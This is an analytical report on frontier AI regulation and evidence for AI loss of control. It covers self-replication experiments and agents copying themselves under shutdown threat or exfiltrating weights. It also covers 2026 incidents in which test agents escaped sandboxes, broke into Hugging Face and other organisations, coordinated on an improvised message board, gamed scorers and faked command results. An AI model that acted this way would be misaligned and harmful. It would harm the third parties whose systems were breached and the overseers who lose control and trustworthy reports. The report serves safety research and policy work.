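California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

SB 53 treats a model evading the control of its developer or user as a "catastrophic risk" only if a single incident could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not ban self-replication or self-improvement. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, which makes a company's own promises enforceable. But the company can change its framework if it publishes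 the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

California's law is clearer than the AI Act about models that a company uses only internally. A developer's published framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. A company running a self-improvement loop on unreleased models would therefore have to consider those risks before it released them.

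The California law's rules on incidents are weaker. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. If the hypothetical model copied its weights to a stranger's server and hurt nobody, the European Code would require a report within five days, but these two parts of the California law would not require one. The developer might still have to report the incident if, outside a test designed to provoke deception, the model had deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

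New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was closer to a red line than anything in California's SB 53, although it too would have left developers to judge what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and made the act more like SB 53.

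### China's framework

China addresses loss of control over AI mainly through guidance. A national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. The first version warned that AI might in future acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to take control from people. Version 2.0 makes preventing loss of control one of its governing principles and calls for AI to remain under human control.

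The framework is not a law, and it does not set a level of ability at which a developer must stop or a deadline for reporting an escaped model. Regulators could later turn its principles into binding standards, and Chinese companies already have reason to take them seriously because the committee works under the government's guidance. For now, a Chinese developer that offers a highly capable model in Europe has more specific duties on loss of control under European law than under the framework at home.

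## Can AI systems already copy themselves without help?

In laboratory tests, several AI systems have set up working copies of themselves without human help during the run. But the researchers always prepared something beforehand, such as a machine with suitable chips, access to that machine, or a target with an easily exploited security flaw. Success rates are hard to interpret unless you know how much the researchers supplied.

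METR ran some of the earliest tests in 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the tests as showing that agents could complete simple but risky operations and outline plausible plans for harder ones, but struggled to carry out long tasks.

### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI had already crossed this line. They tested two openly published models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They told an agent built on each model to start a copy of itself on the machine it was running on, then left it alone. A trial counted as a success only if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. The Llama agent succeeded in five of its ten trials and the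 Qwen agent in nine of ten.

Each agent started in a folder that held its own weights and harness. It could run commands freely, and the machine had enough chips for two copies at once. The agent still had to work out what it consisted of, start the second copy and fix whatever went wrong, which sometimes took more than 30 steps. Neither model ever refused the task, but in three trials the Llama agent never worked out how to copy itself. In another trial, an agent shut down the program running its own model, which ended the attempt.

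Whether these agents crossed the Beijing line depends on what counts as assistance. Nobody programmed the steps beforehand or intervened during the trials. However, a person had asked for the copy, given them access to the weights and supplied the chips, and an agent that needs all of this cannot spread on its own.

Pan and colleagues also thought OpenAI and Google had been too optimistic in giving stronger models, o1 and Gemini, their lowest risk rating for self-replication. But the companies had mostly tested separate skills rather than the whole task. Pan and colleagues could not run their own test on either model because the weights are not public.

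In March 2025 Pan, Dai and colleagues extended their earlier work to 32 systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They asked each agent to set up a copy of itself on a device it already had access to, and 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent at 123 billion.

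These rates are rough because each system had only ten trials. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 40 per cent. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure, since only models above a certain score on LiveBench, a general benchmark, succeeded. Pan and colleagues also saw some agents copy themselves to machines with missing software, a restricted network or too little storage.

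### Tests of separate skills

RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's control, installing them on new computers and staying there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families of tasks.

That score counts a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds in only 7 per cent of its attempts has about an even chance of passing, so an agent that usually fails could still have achieved this score. This method suits a test of whether an ability exists, but it does not measure how reliable the ability is.

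The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Institute's results by skill for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both models did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on other skills were more mixed. Even so, models could not reliably pass the identity checks an agent would face when renting a cloud server.

The Institute later reported that success rates on its replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, figures that Air and colleagues quote. These results show fast progress on simplified tasks in controlled settings, but they do not mean that an AI system has a 60 per cent chance of escaping.

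SOCK, the benchmark by Raizada and colleagues, tested eight models on five tasks in 2025 and recorded 26 passes out of 40. The tasks were much simpler than those at Fudan. One required an agent to copy its own program file within a folder. Another required it to place a copy in a neighbouring virtual machine and report its location, but not to run it. In two of the tasks, an agent could pass with a harmless command or script instead of a copy. The virtual machines had about one gigabyte of storage, far too little for the weights of models like these, so the agents copied program files at most.

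Raizada and colleagues left out obtaining money and computing power because they found these too complex to simulate. Their overall score also rewards speed and low resource use. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last despite passing all five tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first after passing two. The number of tasks passed is more informative for judging danger, because a model that is slow to copy itself can still succeed.

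### Agents facing termination

In February 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a test in which copying itself would help an agent, but nobody asked it to. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, told each agent to keep a service available on a cluster of machines. The agent was itself the service, and an automated process kept shutting down its running instances. The process also kept removing new instances started in the same managed group, so to succeed, the agent had to create a separate group that the process did not touch.

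Of the 21 model variants, 18 launched new instances in at least some trials, but only 7 ever created the separate group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70 per cent of trials, DeepSeek-V3 in 50 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40 per cent. Others, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, launched new instances every time but always in the group that was being shut down.

Some agents also made far more copies than they needed. Claude Sonnet 4 went beyond three instances in 90 per cent of its trials. One agent had already created a stable replacement, but the original group was still shrinking, so it took this as a sign of failure and created another. Agents could therefore make extra copies because they misjudge when a job is finished, even without any drive to survive.

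The agents had permission to manage the cluster and a ready-made package for starting new instances, so the test was closer to cloud software adding servers for a busy online shop than to an escape. For company-hosted models such as Claude, the new instances also could not include the model's weights, which stayed with the developer. The models were already fairly old when the report was published. Elsewhere in the report, Liu and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

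### Why success on single steps says little about the whole

Suppose copying to a new machine takes ten steps, and an agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step it reaches. Its chance of completing all ten is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance at each step, it falls to about 11 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, a system that looks far from replicating may need only somewhat better reliability at each step. An agent with a 95 per cent success rate at each step completes the whole chain 60 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it does so 90 per cent of the time.

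These figures hold only if one failure ends the attempt. If an agent with a 35 per cent chance of success could start again ten times, with the same chance each time, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. An agent can often start again in a simulated network, but on a real one, a failed break-in might alert the owner or lock the agent out.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

Earlier replication tests gave the agent access to the target, while other researchers studied hacking separately. In May 2026, Air and colleagues combined the two for what they believe was the first time. Their agents had to find a security flaw in a web application, use it to take control of the server, transfer a model there and get the model to answer requests.

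The table gives the results on the first target. The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model rather than themselves.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
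| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Qwen3.6-27B had the best result of any model that copied itself, at 33 per cent. The higher figure of 81 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6, is not a rate of self-replication in the strict sense.

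Air and colleagues emphasise the rates that exclude refusals because they wanted to measure ability. Refusals would still matter in practice, since GPT-5.4 declined more than half the time, but they were unreliable. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of runs on the first target, none on the second and 78 per cent on the third, and different wording could overcome its refusals. Anyone with an open model's weights can also remove its safety training.

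Air and colleagues tracked nine steps in the replication attempts of Qwen3.5-122B, and the agent's success rate at each step ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. On average it completed a step about 83 per cent of the time, but because failures compound over a long chain, it completed all nine in only 19 per cent of runs. The weakest point was the handover from the agent that had broken in to the helper meant to do the copying. A better harness might therefore raise the completion rate for full runs without any change to the model.

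One step also explains most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. In runs without refusals, Opus 4.5 started the model on the target 70 per cent of the time, but the model answered requests in less than a quarter of those runs. Opus 4.6 completed that last step in 85 per cent of cases. At that rate, Opus 4.5 would have produced a working copy in about 60 per cent of runs instead of 16 per cent. Opus 4.6 came out three months after Opus 4.5, so replication test results can go out of date within months.

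Copies could make further copies, though less often. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 per cent of runs on a second target and 6 per cent on a third, again without refusals. In these runs, the researchers' software restored each copy from a saved state and started it for the next round. When the agents had to do this themselves, 2 of 32 runs produced a working copy.

The chain that reached a fourth machine used Qwen3.6-27B on rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and took 2 hours and 41 minutes. If the model's 33 per cent success rate on the first target held for every target, about 4 per cent of runs would have three successes in a row. Air and colleagues describe a single run, which proves that such a chain is possible but not that it is likely.

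### How the targets differ from real networks

The researchers built the target applications themselves and gave each one a single, fairly simple flaw. Such flaws are common in real software, but the targets had none of the firewalls, limits on repeated requests or intrusion alarms that usually protect it. Each application also stored login details for the server it ran on, which real ones rarely do. On a real network, an intruder would usually need several more steps to get from the application to the server.

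The researchers also told the agents which server to attack and made sure that it had the right chips and enough storage. Only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable chips. Air and colleagues think that finding one that is also reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test whether the agents could do this.

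The results may also understate what AI systems can do. The researchers did not train any model for the task or tune the harnesses to particular models, as a criminal might. The newest Claude and GPT models they tested date from February and March 2026, and later models may be more capable. Since the experiment, agents have broken into real organisations' systems, so the evidence for that step no longer comes only from artificial targets.

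An agent could rent a machine instead of breaking into one. Air and colleagues put the rent for a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $730 to $1,460 a month. The larger Qwen model needs two newer chips, which cost about $3,650 to $5,840 a month. The $2,000 rent in the earlier population example is therefore realistic for a small model but too low for a larger one. The experiment did not test whether an agent could earn enough to pay either bill, or pass the checks needed to open an account.

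### Do agents copy themselves unasked?

The 2025 study by Zhang and others found that more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. It comes closest to showing what agents do when nobody tells them to copy anything. But the agents had access to a cluster where adding copies is a normal way to handle heavy demand, so some may have been trying to meet that demand rather than to gain independence.

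Liu and colleagues, whose team includes several of the same researchers, describe an earlier experiment of this kind in more detail. Agents had to keep a busy service running and were not told to copy themselves. Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to replicate more, but some highly capable models stayed within their limits throughout. Models that reasoned explicitly before acting were generally more restrained. Some models copied themselves less when resources were scarce, while the threat of shutdown could make them replicate even when they had been told not to.

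That last result is the most worrying, because it involves copying despite an explicit rule against it. Other experiments also suggest that threats can trigger such behaviour. In a 2024 experiment cited by Air and colleagues, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control group. Other researchers found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced.

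The contrast with the control group suggests that the threat caused the behaviour, but does not explain why. Some models may have been playing the part the scenario seemed to call for. There is much less sign of the behaviour outside such scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as ability rose. Most agents in ordinary use are not threatened with replacement, but some will come across such a threat in an email or a log file.

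### Why two studies of the same ability disagree

The Fudan group announced that AI could already replicate, while many readers took RepliBench as evidence that it could not. In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies, including the 2025 Fudan paper and RepliBench. Three raters judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. They rated autonomous replication "weakly plausible" based on the Fudan paper and "weakly implausible" based on RepliBench. These labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

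The review gave both studies the same scores, reasonable on the first criterion and "proceed with caution" on the other two. It attributes their disagreement partly to design, since RepliBench tested many separate tasks while the Fudan group tested fewer tasks but joined them together.

The two studies also gave agents different amounts of help. The Fudan agents received a machine to copy themselves to, whereas RepliBench also tested whether agents could obtain one, so an agent could easily pass the Fudan test but fail parts of RepliBench. Together, the results suggest that in early 2025 some agents could copy themselves to a machine they were given, but lacked some of the skills needed to get and keep one. Neither study showed an agent replicating repeatedly while acquiring resources and avoiding detection.

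The review rates replication "speculative" overall because its rules require that label when equal numbers of studies support each side. The same label covers very poor evidence, so it makes two reasonable but different experiments sound worse than they are.

The reviewers stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so they did not rate the experiments by Air and colleagues. If those were also rated "weakly plausible", two of the three studies would support the ability, and the overall label would probably change to match. A higher rating would be hard to justify while the targets are artificial. Finding out whether an agent could spread across the internet would require letting it try, and the review notes that responsible researchers may never be able to produce strong real-world evidence for the most dangerous abilities.

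### The judgement in 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control. They found that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. Agents also lost track of long tasks and often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles. They wrote that the gap between the laboratory demonstrations and an ability to persist despite shutdown attempts "remains large", although the relevant skills were improving.

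Three months later, Air and colleagues weakened part of that case. An agent that takes over a server doesn't have to pass an identity check, and Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the report, could complete the whole process on an easy target. But the broader conclusion still looks sound. An agent that cannot rent a machine has to find a vulnerable one with the right chips, and no experiment has shown copies surviving for weeks while people try to remove them.

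The strongest models face a further barrier because their developers control the weights. In principle, such a model could get around this by training a successor instead of copying itself. Hintze (2026) explored this idea in November in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, using tiny language models that write a short program for training their own offspring, which could then do the same. Hintze also asked nine leading AI models to write such a program, and five produced one that worked for at least two generations. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the other four, never answered because its provider's content filter blocked the request, although it had written the study's other programs as a coding assistant.

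These offspring could do almost nothing except reproduce. Passing on useful knowledge was much harder. Hintze had a small pre-trained model, Qwen3-0.6B, generate text to train a successor. The successor learned the reproduction program almost exactly but only part of its parent's knowledge. Each generation needed billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and days of computing time. Hintze considers this method technically and economically infeasible for large models at present.

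## Have AI systems taken access or resources without permission, and how did developers respond?

Between 20 and 28 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each discovered that AI agents had targeted real people or organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The agents had broken into at least four organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Although these agents acted outside an artificial network, the setting was unusual because the testers had asked them to hack something and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

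### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve secret text. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

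Some of the tasks were impossible, because the specified flaw did not lead to the flag. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other routes, and found they could leave notes for one another on a server that OpenAI used to supply software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents also used the server to reach the internet, where they found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed, from 11 to 13 July.

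According to OpenAI's incident report, the AI systems ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, obtained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected private test data and login details for other Hugging Face services, including its internal messaging platform. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They turned a sandbox rented by another company's customer into a relay and kept files in a stranger's storage account.

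None of this was authorised, as the instructions restricted each agent to the specified flaw. METR found that agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

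### Spreading without copying

The agents did not need to replicate to carry out this attack. They kept running at OpenAI and placed a short control script on Hugging Face's machines to fetch commands and send back results. The data OpenAI describes them taking was credentials, code and test files rather than model weights.

The group instead grew by recruiting other agents. Six hours after the first note on the main message board, 76 agents were posting there. When the attack began, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board joined the attack. One agent running low on its budget passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more time, and the newcomer went on to send hundreds of assignments to others. OpenAI itself had started all of these agents. An agent has much less reason to copy itself when its developer is already running thousands of others like it, and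 a ban on self-copying would not cover an agent that persuades other agents to help.

The access also outlasted the agents that had obtained it. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to become administrators again. In the same run, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Shutting down the first agents would therefore not have been enough, because anyone who later found the key could use it to regain their access.

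### What were the agents trying to achieve?

METR used AI models to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
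| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 agents focused mainly on the scorer, the software that decides whether an agent has passed, while about 30 mainly sought solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI describes the incident more simply, as an attempt to cheat by finding the answers. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because METR found the two aims hard to separate in many agents.

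Many of the agents did not need the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore spent much of their work on the board making a cheat look legitimate, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to get past the check they expected. METR understands that OpenAI had not included any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

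This is poor evidence that AI systems seek power for its own sake. The agents wanted access because they thought it might help them pass a test. The agent that handed out so many assignments hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to attack, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. (METR adds that its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of time.)

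Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis requires only that power be useful for many goals, and in this case the modest goal of passing a test led hundreds of agents to collect passwords and administrator rights. Two-thirds of the agents that METR classified sought infrastructure or login details, broadly defined. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them, which is close to gathering power before having a use for it.

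The agents' behaviour fits the thesis less well on survival. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, such as crashing the program they needed to attack, so that others could learn from the result. One wrote "Sacrifice rational" when it agreed to end its run early. Agents that recruited volunteers often looked for those with little of their budget left. Some volunteers believed they had less to lose because they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag. Another agent abandoned a similar experiment because it might fail its own task. Staying switched on seems to have mattered to the agents only as far as it helped the task or the group.

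OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular time stamp, but the site didn't allow it to set the time. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time stamp and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. It had also trained its models to work together using an official tool, and thinks they carried the habit over to unofficial channels.

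The test's design made matters worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) were ones no OpenAI model had solved, yet these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to work. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that giving the models the instructions and harness it uses in its products could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. If that result holds up, a model that is fairly safe in one setting can be dangerous in another.

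These findings about motives are tentative. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR did not check the model's classifications in detail and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could redact the published report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Nor did it investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the only account of that comes from OpenAI.

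People at Hugging Face reached a similar view of the motive from their own records. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. METR also found that one agent avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds, and that another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

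### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations.

Authorisation is harder to judge here than in the OpenAI case. The prompts told Claude to find a flag by breaking into another machine, and said that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, it did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular. Claude had permission to attack, but only because the testers believed that it could not reach real systems.

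In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's system and obtained login details and access to a database containing several hundred rows of data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.

Mythos 5, another Claude model, came closest to acquiring resources in the ordinary sense. It decided to publish a malicious software package on a public registry, but needed an email address to create an account. The first email providers it tried required a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money for one, failed, and then found a free email provider that worked. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so it was online. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's login details to reach more of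 the company's systems.

In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

According to Anthropic, Claude did not copy itself out or pursue a goal of its own in any of these runs. The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That description is fair for the research model, which stopped when it understood its situation, although Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner. It is much less convincing for Opus 4.7, which understood its situation and continued. An independent review, which Anthropic was discussing with METR, would be useful because the company's conclusions about motives rest on its own reading of the transcripts.

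Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A developer can easily miss behaviour this rare when it has far more transcripts than its staff can read. The rate is not the chance that Claude will attack someone outside the test, since most runs may have given it no reason to look beyond the test.

### The UK tests with an open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents internet access on purpose and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, according to its technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*. The actions occurred in ten of the attempts, from 25 to 28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the models would require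 knowing how many attempts each one made.

*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes one case in which agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The agents were trying to gain influence over a person, which a rule about passwords and servers would not cover. The attempts failed, and the AI Security Institute knew of no real-world harm.

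The agents were solving a challenge AISI had set, and Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told them what they must not do online. A human tester would not need to be told not to invent people to deceive a stranger. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI had not expected behaviour this serious.

### Which proposed red lines did they cross?

The World Economic Forum proposal is the clearest on whether these incidents crossed a red line. It bans AI systems from breaking into computer systems, even at a human's request, so the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three incidents all crossed that line. Claude's belief that it was in a simulation would not excuse it. AISI's agents crossed the line only if the ban covers failed attempts.

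The Hugging Face agents also crossed the Beijing line on power-seeking under any reasonable reading of "unduly", since a test of one software flaw cannot justify administrator access to another company's machines. The word is harder to apply to Mythos 5's failed search for money to pay for a phone number. The sum was presumably small, so a person would have to decide whether the size of the gain or the lack of permission matters more.

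Whether agents have crossed the Beijing line on deception is harder to judge. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, agents had faked results by making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. These fakes were small experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than their developers. The line covers systems that can *consistently* mislead designers or regulators, which nobody has shown these models can do. A future model that used the same skill against designers or regulators might cross the line without anyone noticing.

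No agent in these incidents is known to have crossed the lines on self-replication or self-improvement. Of the Global Call's examples on loss of control, only the termination principle would therefore have applied. It requires that people can immediately shut a system down. OpenAI could shut its agents down, but took a long time to realise that it needed to.

### How quickly did anyone intervene?

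OpenAI had several chances to act before the break-in. Agents were leaving each other notes by mid-May, and on 26 May some got onto the internet against the rules. An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised against stopping the test, saying it wasn't necessary.

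OpenAI first intervened firmly on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the server. Responders discovered that agents had given themselves administrator access, took the server offline, cancelled the agents' login details and blocked the route they had used. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, with the same models working on the same impossible tasks. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents found another route and were back on the internet.

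OpenAI did not end the Hugging Face attack. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July for reasons that METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alarm about suspicious activity inside OpenAI led to the discovery that its agents were probably the attackers.

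| Case | First event | Discovery | First halt | Time from event to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early rule-breaking | 26 May | Around 26 May | 5 July | 40 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic | April | 23–24 July | 23 July | About 3 months |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July or soon after | At least 3 days |

On 20 July, soon after discovering the link, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and told Hugging Face. By 23 July it believed that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family that it had overlooked on its own computers. Finding every copy of a model would be far harder if some were running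 on other people's computers.

Anthropic was slow to discover its incidents but stopped testing on much weaker evidence. It halted all its cyber tests on the first day of its review, when it had found only transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. AISI began investigating within an hour of noticing unusual activity, according to Cyber Daily, and then ended the tests.

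In each case, the organisation running the tests decided for itself whether to stop. OpenAI based its 27 June decision on advice from on-call staff, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the message board even after the server crashed. After 20 July, teams from across the company reported regularly to its executives.

OpenAI also gave up relatively little by halting, because the halt applied to internal tests and to models the company had no plans to sell, and its products stayed available throughout. These July decisions are therefore a poor guide to whether a developer would withdraw a profitable model on similar evidence.

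After repairing its systems, OpenAI kept ExploitGym disabled and decided case by case which other work could resume, with tighter network limits and more monitoring. It also locked away the research model's weights, so METR could not run experiments on the model it was investigating.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the company's failure to act on what it had seen. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a serious alarm and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. It estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, and on 27 June staff correctly identified what the agents were doing but let them continue, so a missing alarm was not the problem. The 30-minute rule addresses this by making a pause the default, but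 it works only if staff follow it when they are under pressure to finish a test.

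## Where does AI-assisted research end and self-improvement begin?

A line on self-improvement is harder to draw than one on self-copying or resource acquisition, because AI has helped to build AI for years and hardly anyone objects to all of it. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose algorithms and automatic tests select which ones go into the next round. The company used it in chip design and in training AI models. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to monitor and debug that model's own training. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Chinese essay on regulating self-improvement, describes both cases and treats what companies have shown so far as partial self-improvement. In full self-improvement, as the essay describes it, an AI system finds its own weaknesses, proposes and makes a change, submits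 it to an independent evaluation, and needs people less with every round.

The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) covers both AI-assisted research and fully autonomous AI development. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, warned of a model that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements". That wording does not exclude human involvement. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise defines RSI as a loop in which a system improves its own architecture, training process or code, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Anthropic's much stricter definition, given in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), is an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

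Yet @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that RSI was already starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He meant that AI was getting better at developing the next generation of AI. A treaty that simply banned "recursive self-improvement" would immediately put the leading developers in breach if it used the term as he does, but under Anthropic's definition it would ban something that nobody is known to have done.

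### Weak and strong recursion

In his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, proposed separate names for the two ideas. *Weak recursion* means that a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. *Strong recursion* means that a technology can plan and develop its successor by itself. Ball thinks no technology has ever done this. People don't do it either, since each generation passes on its knowledge but does not design better brains for its children.

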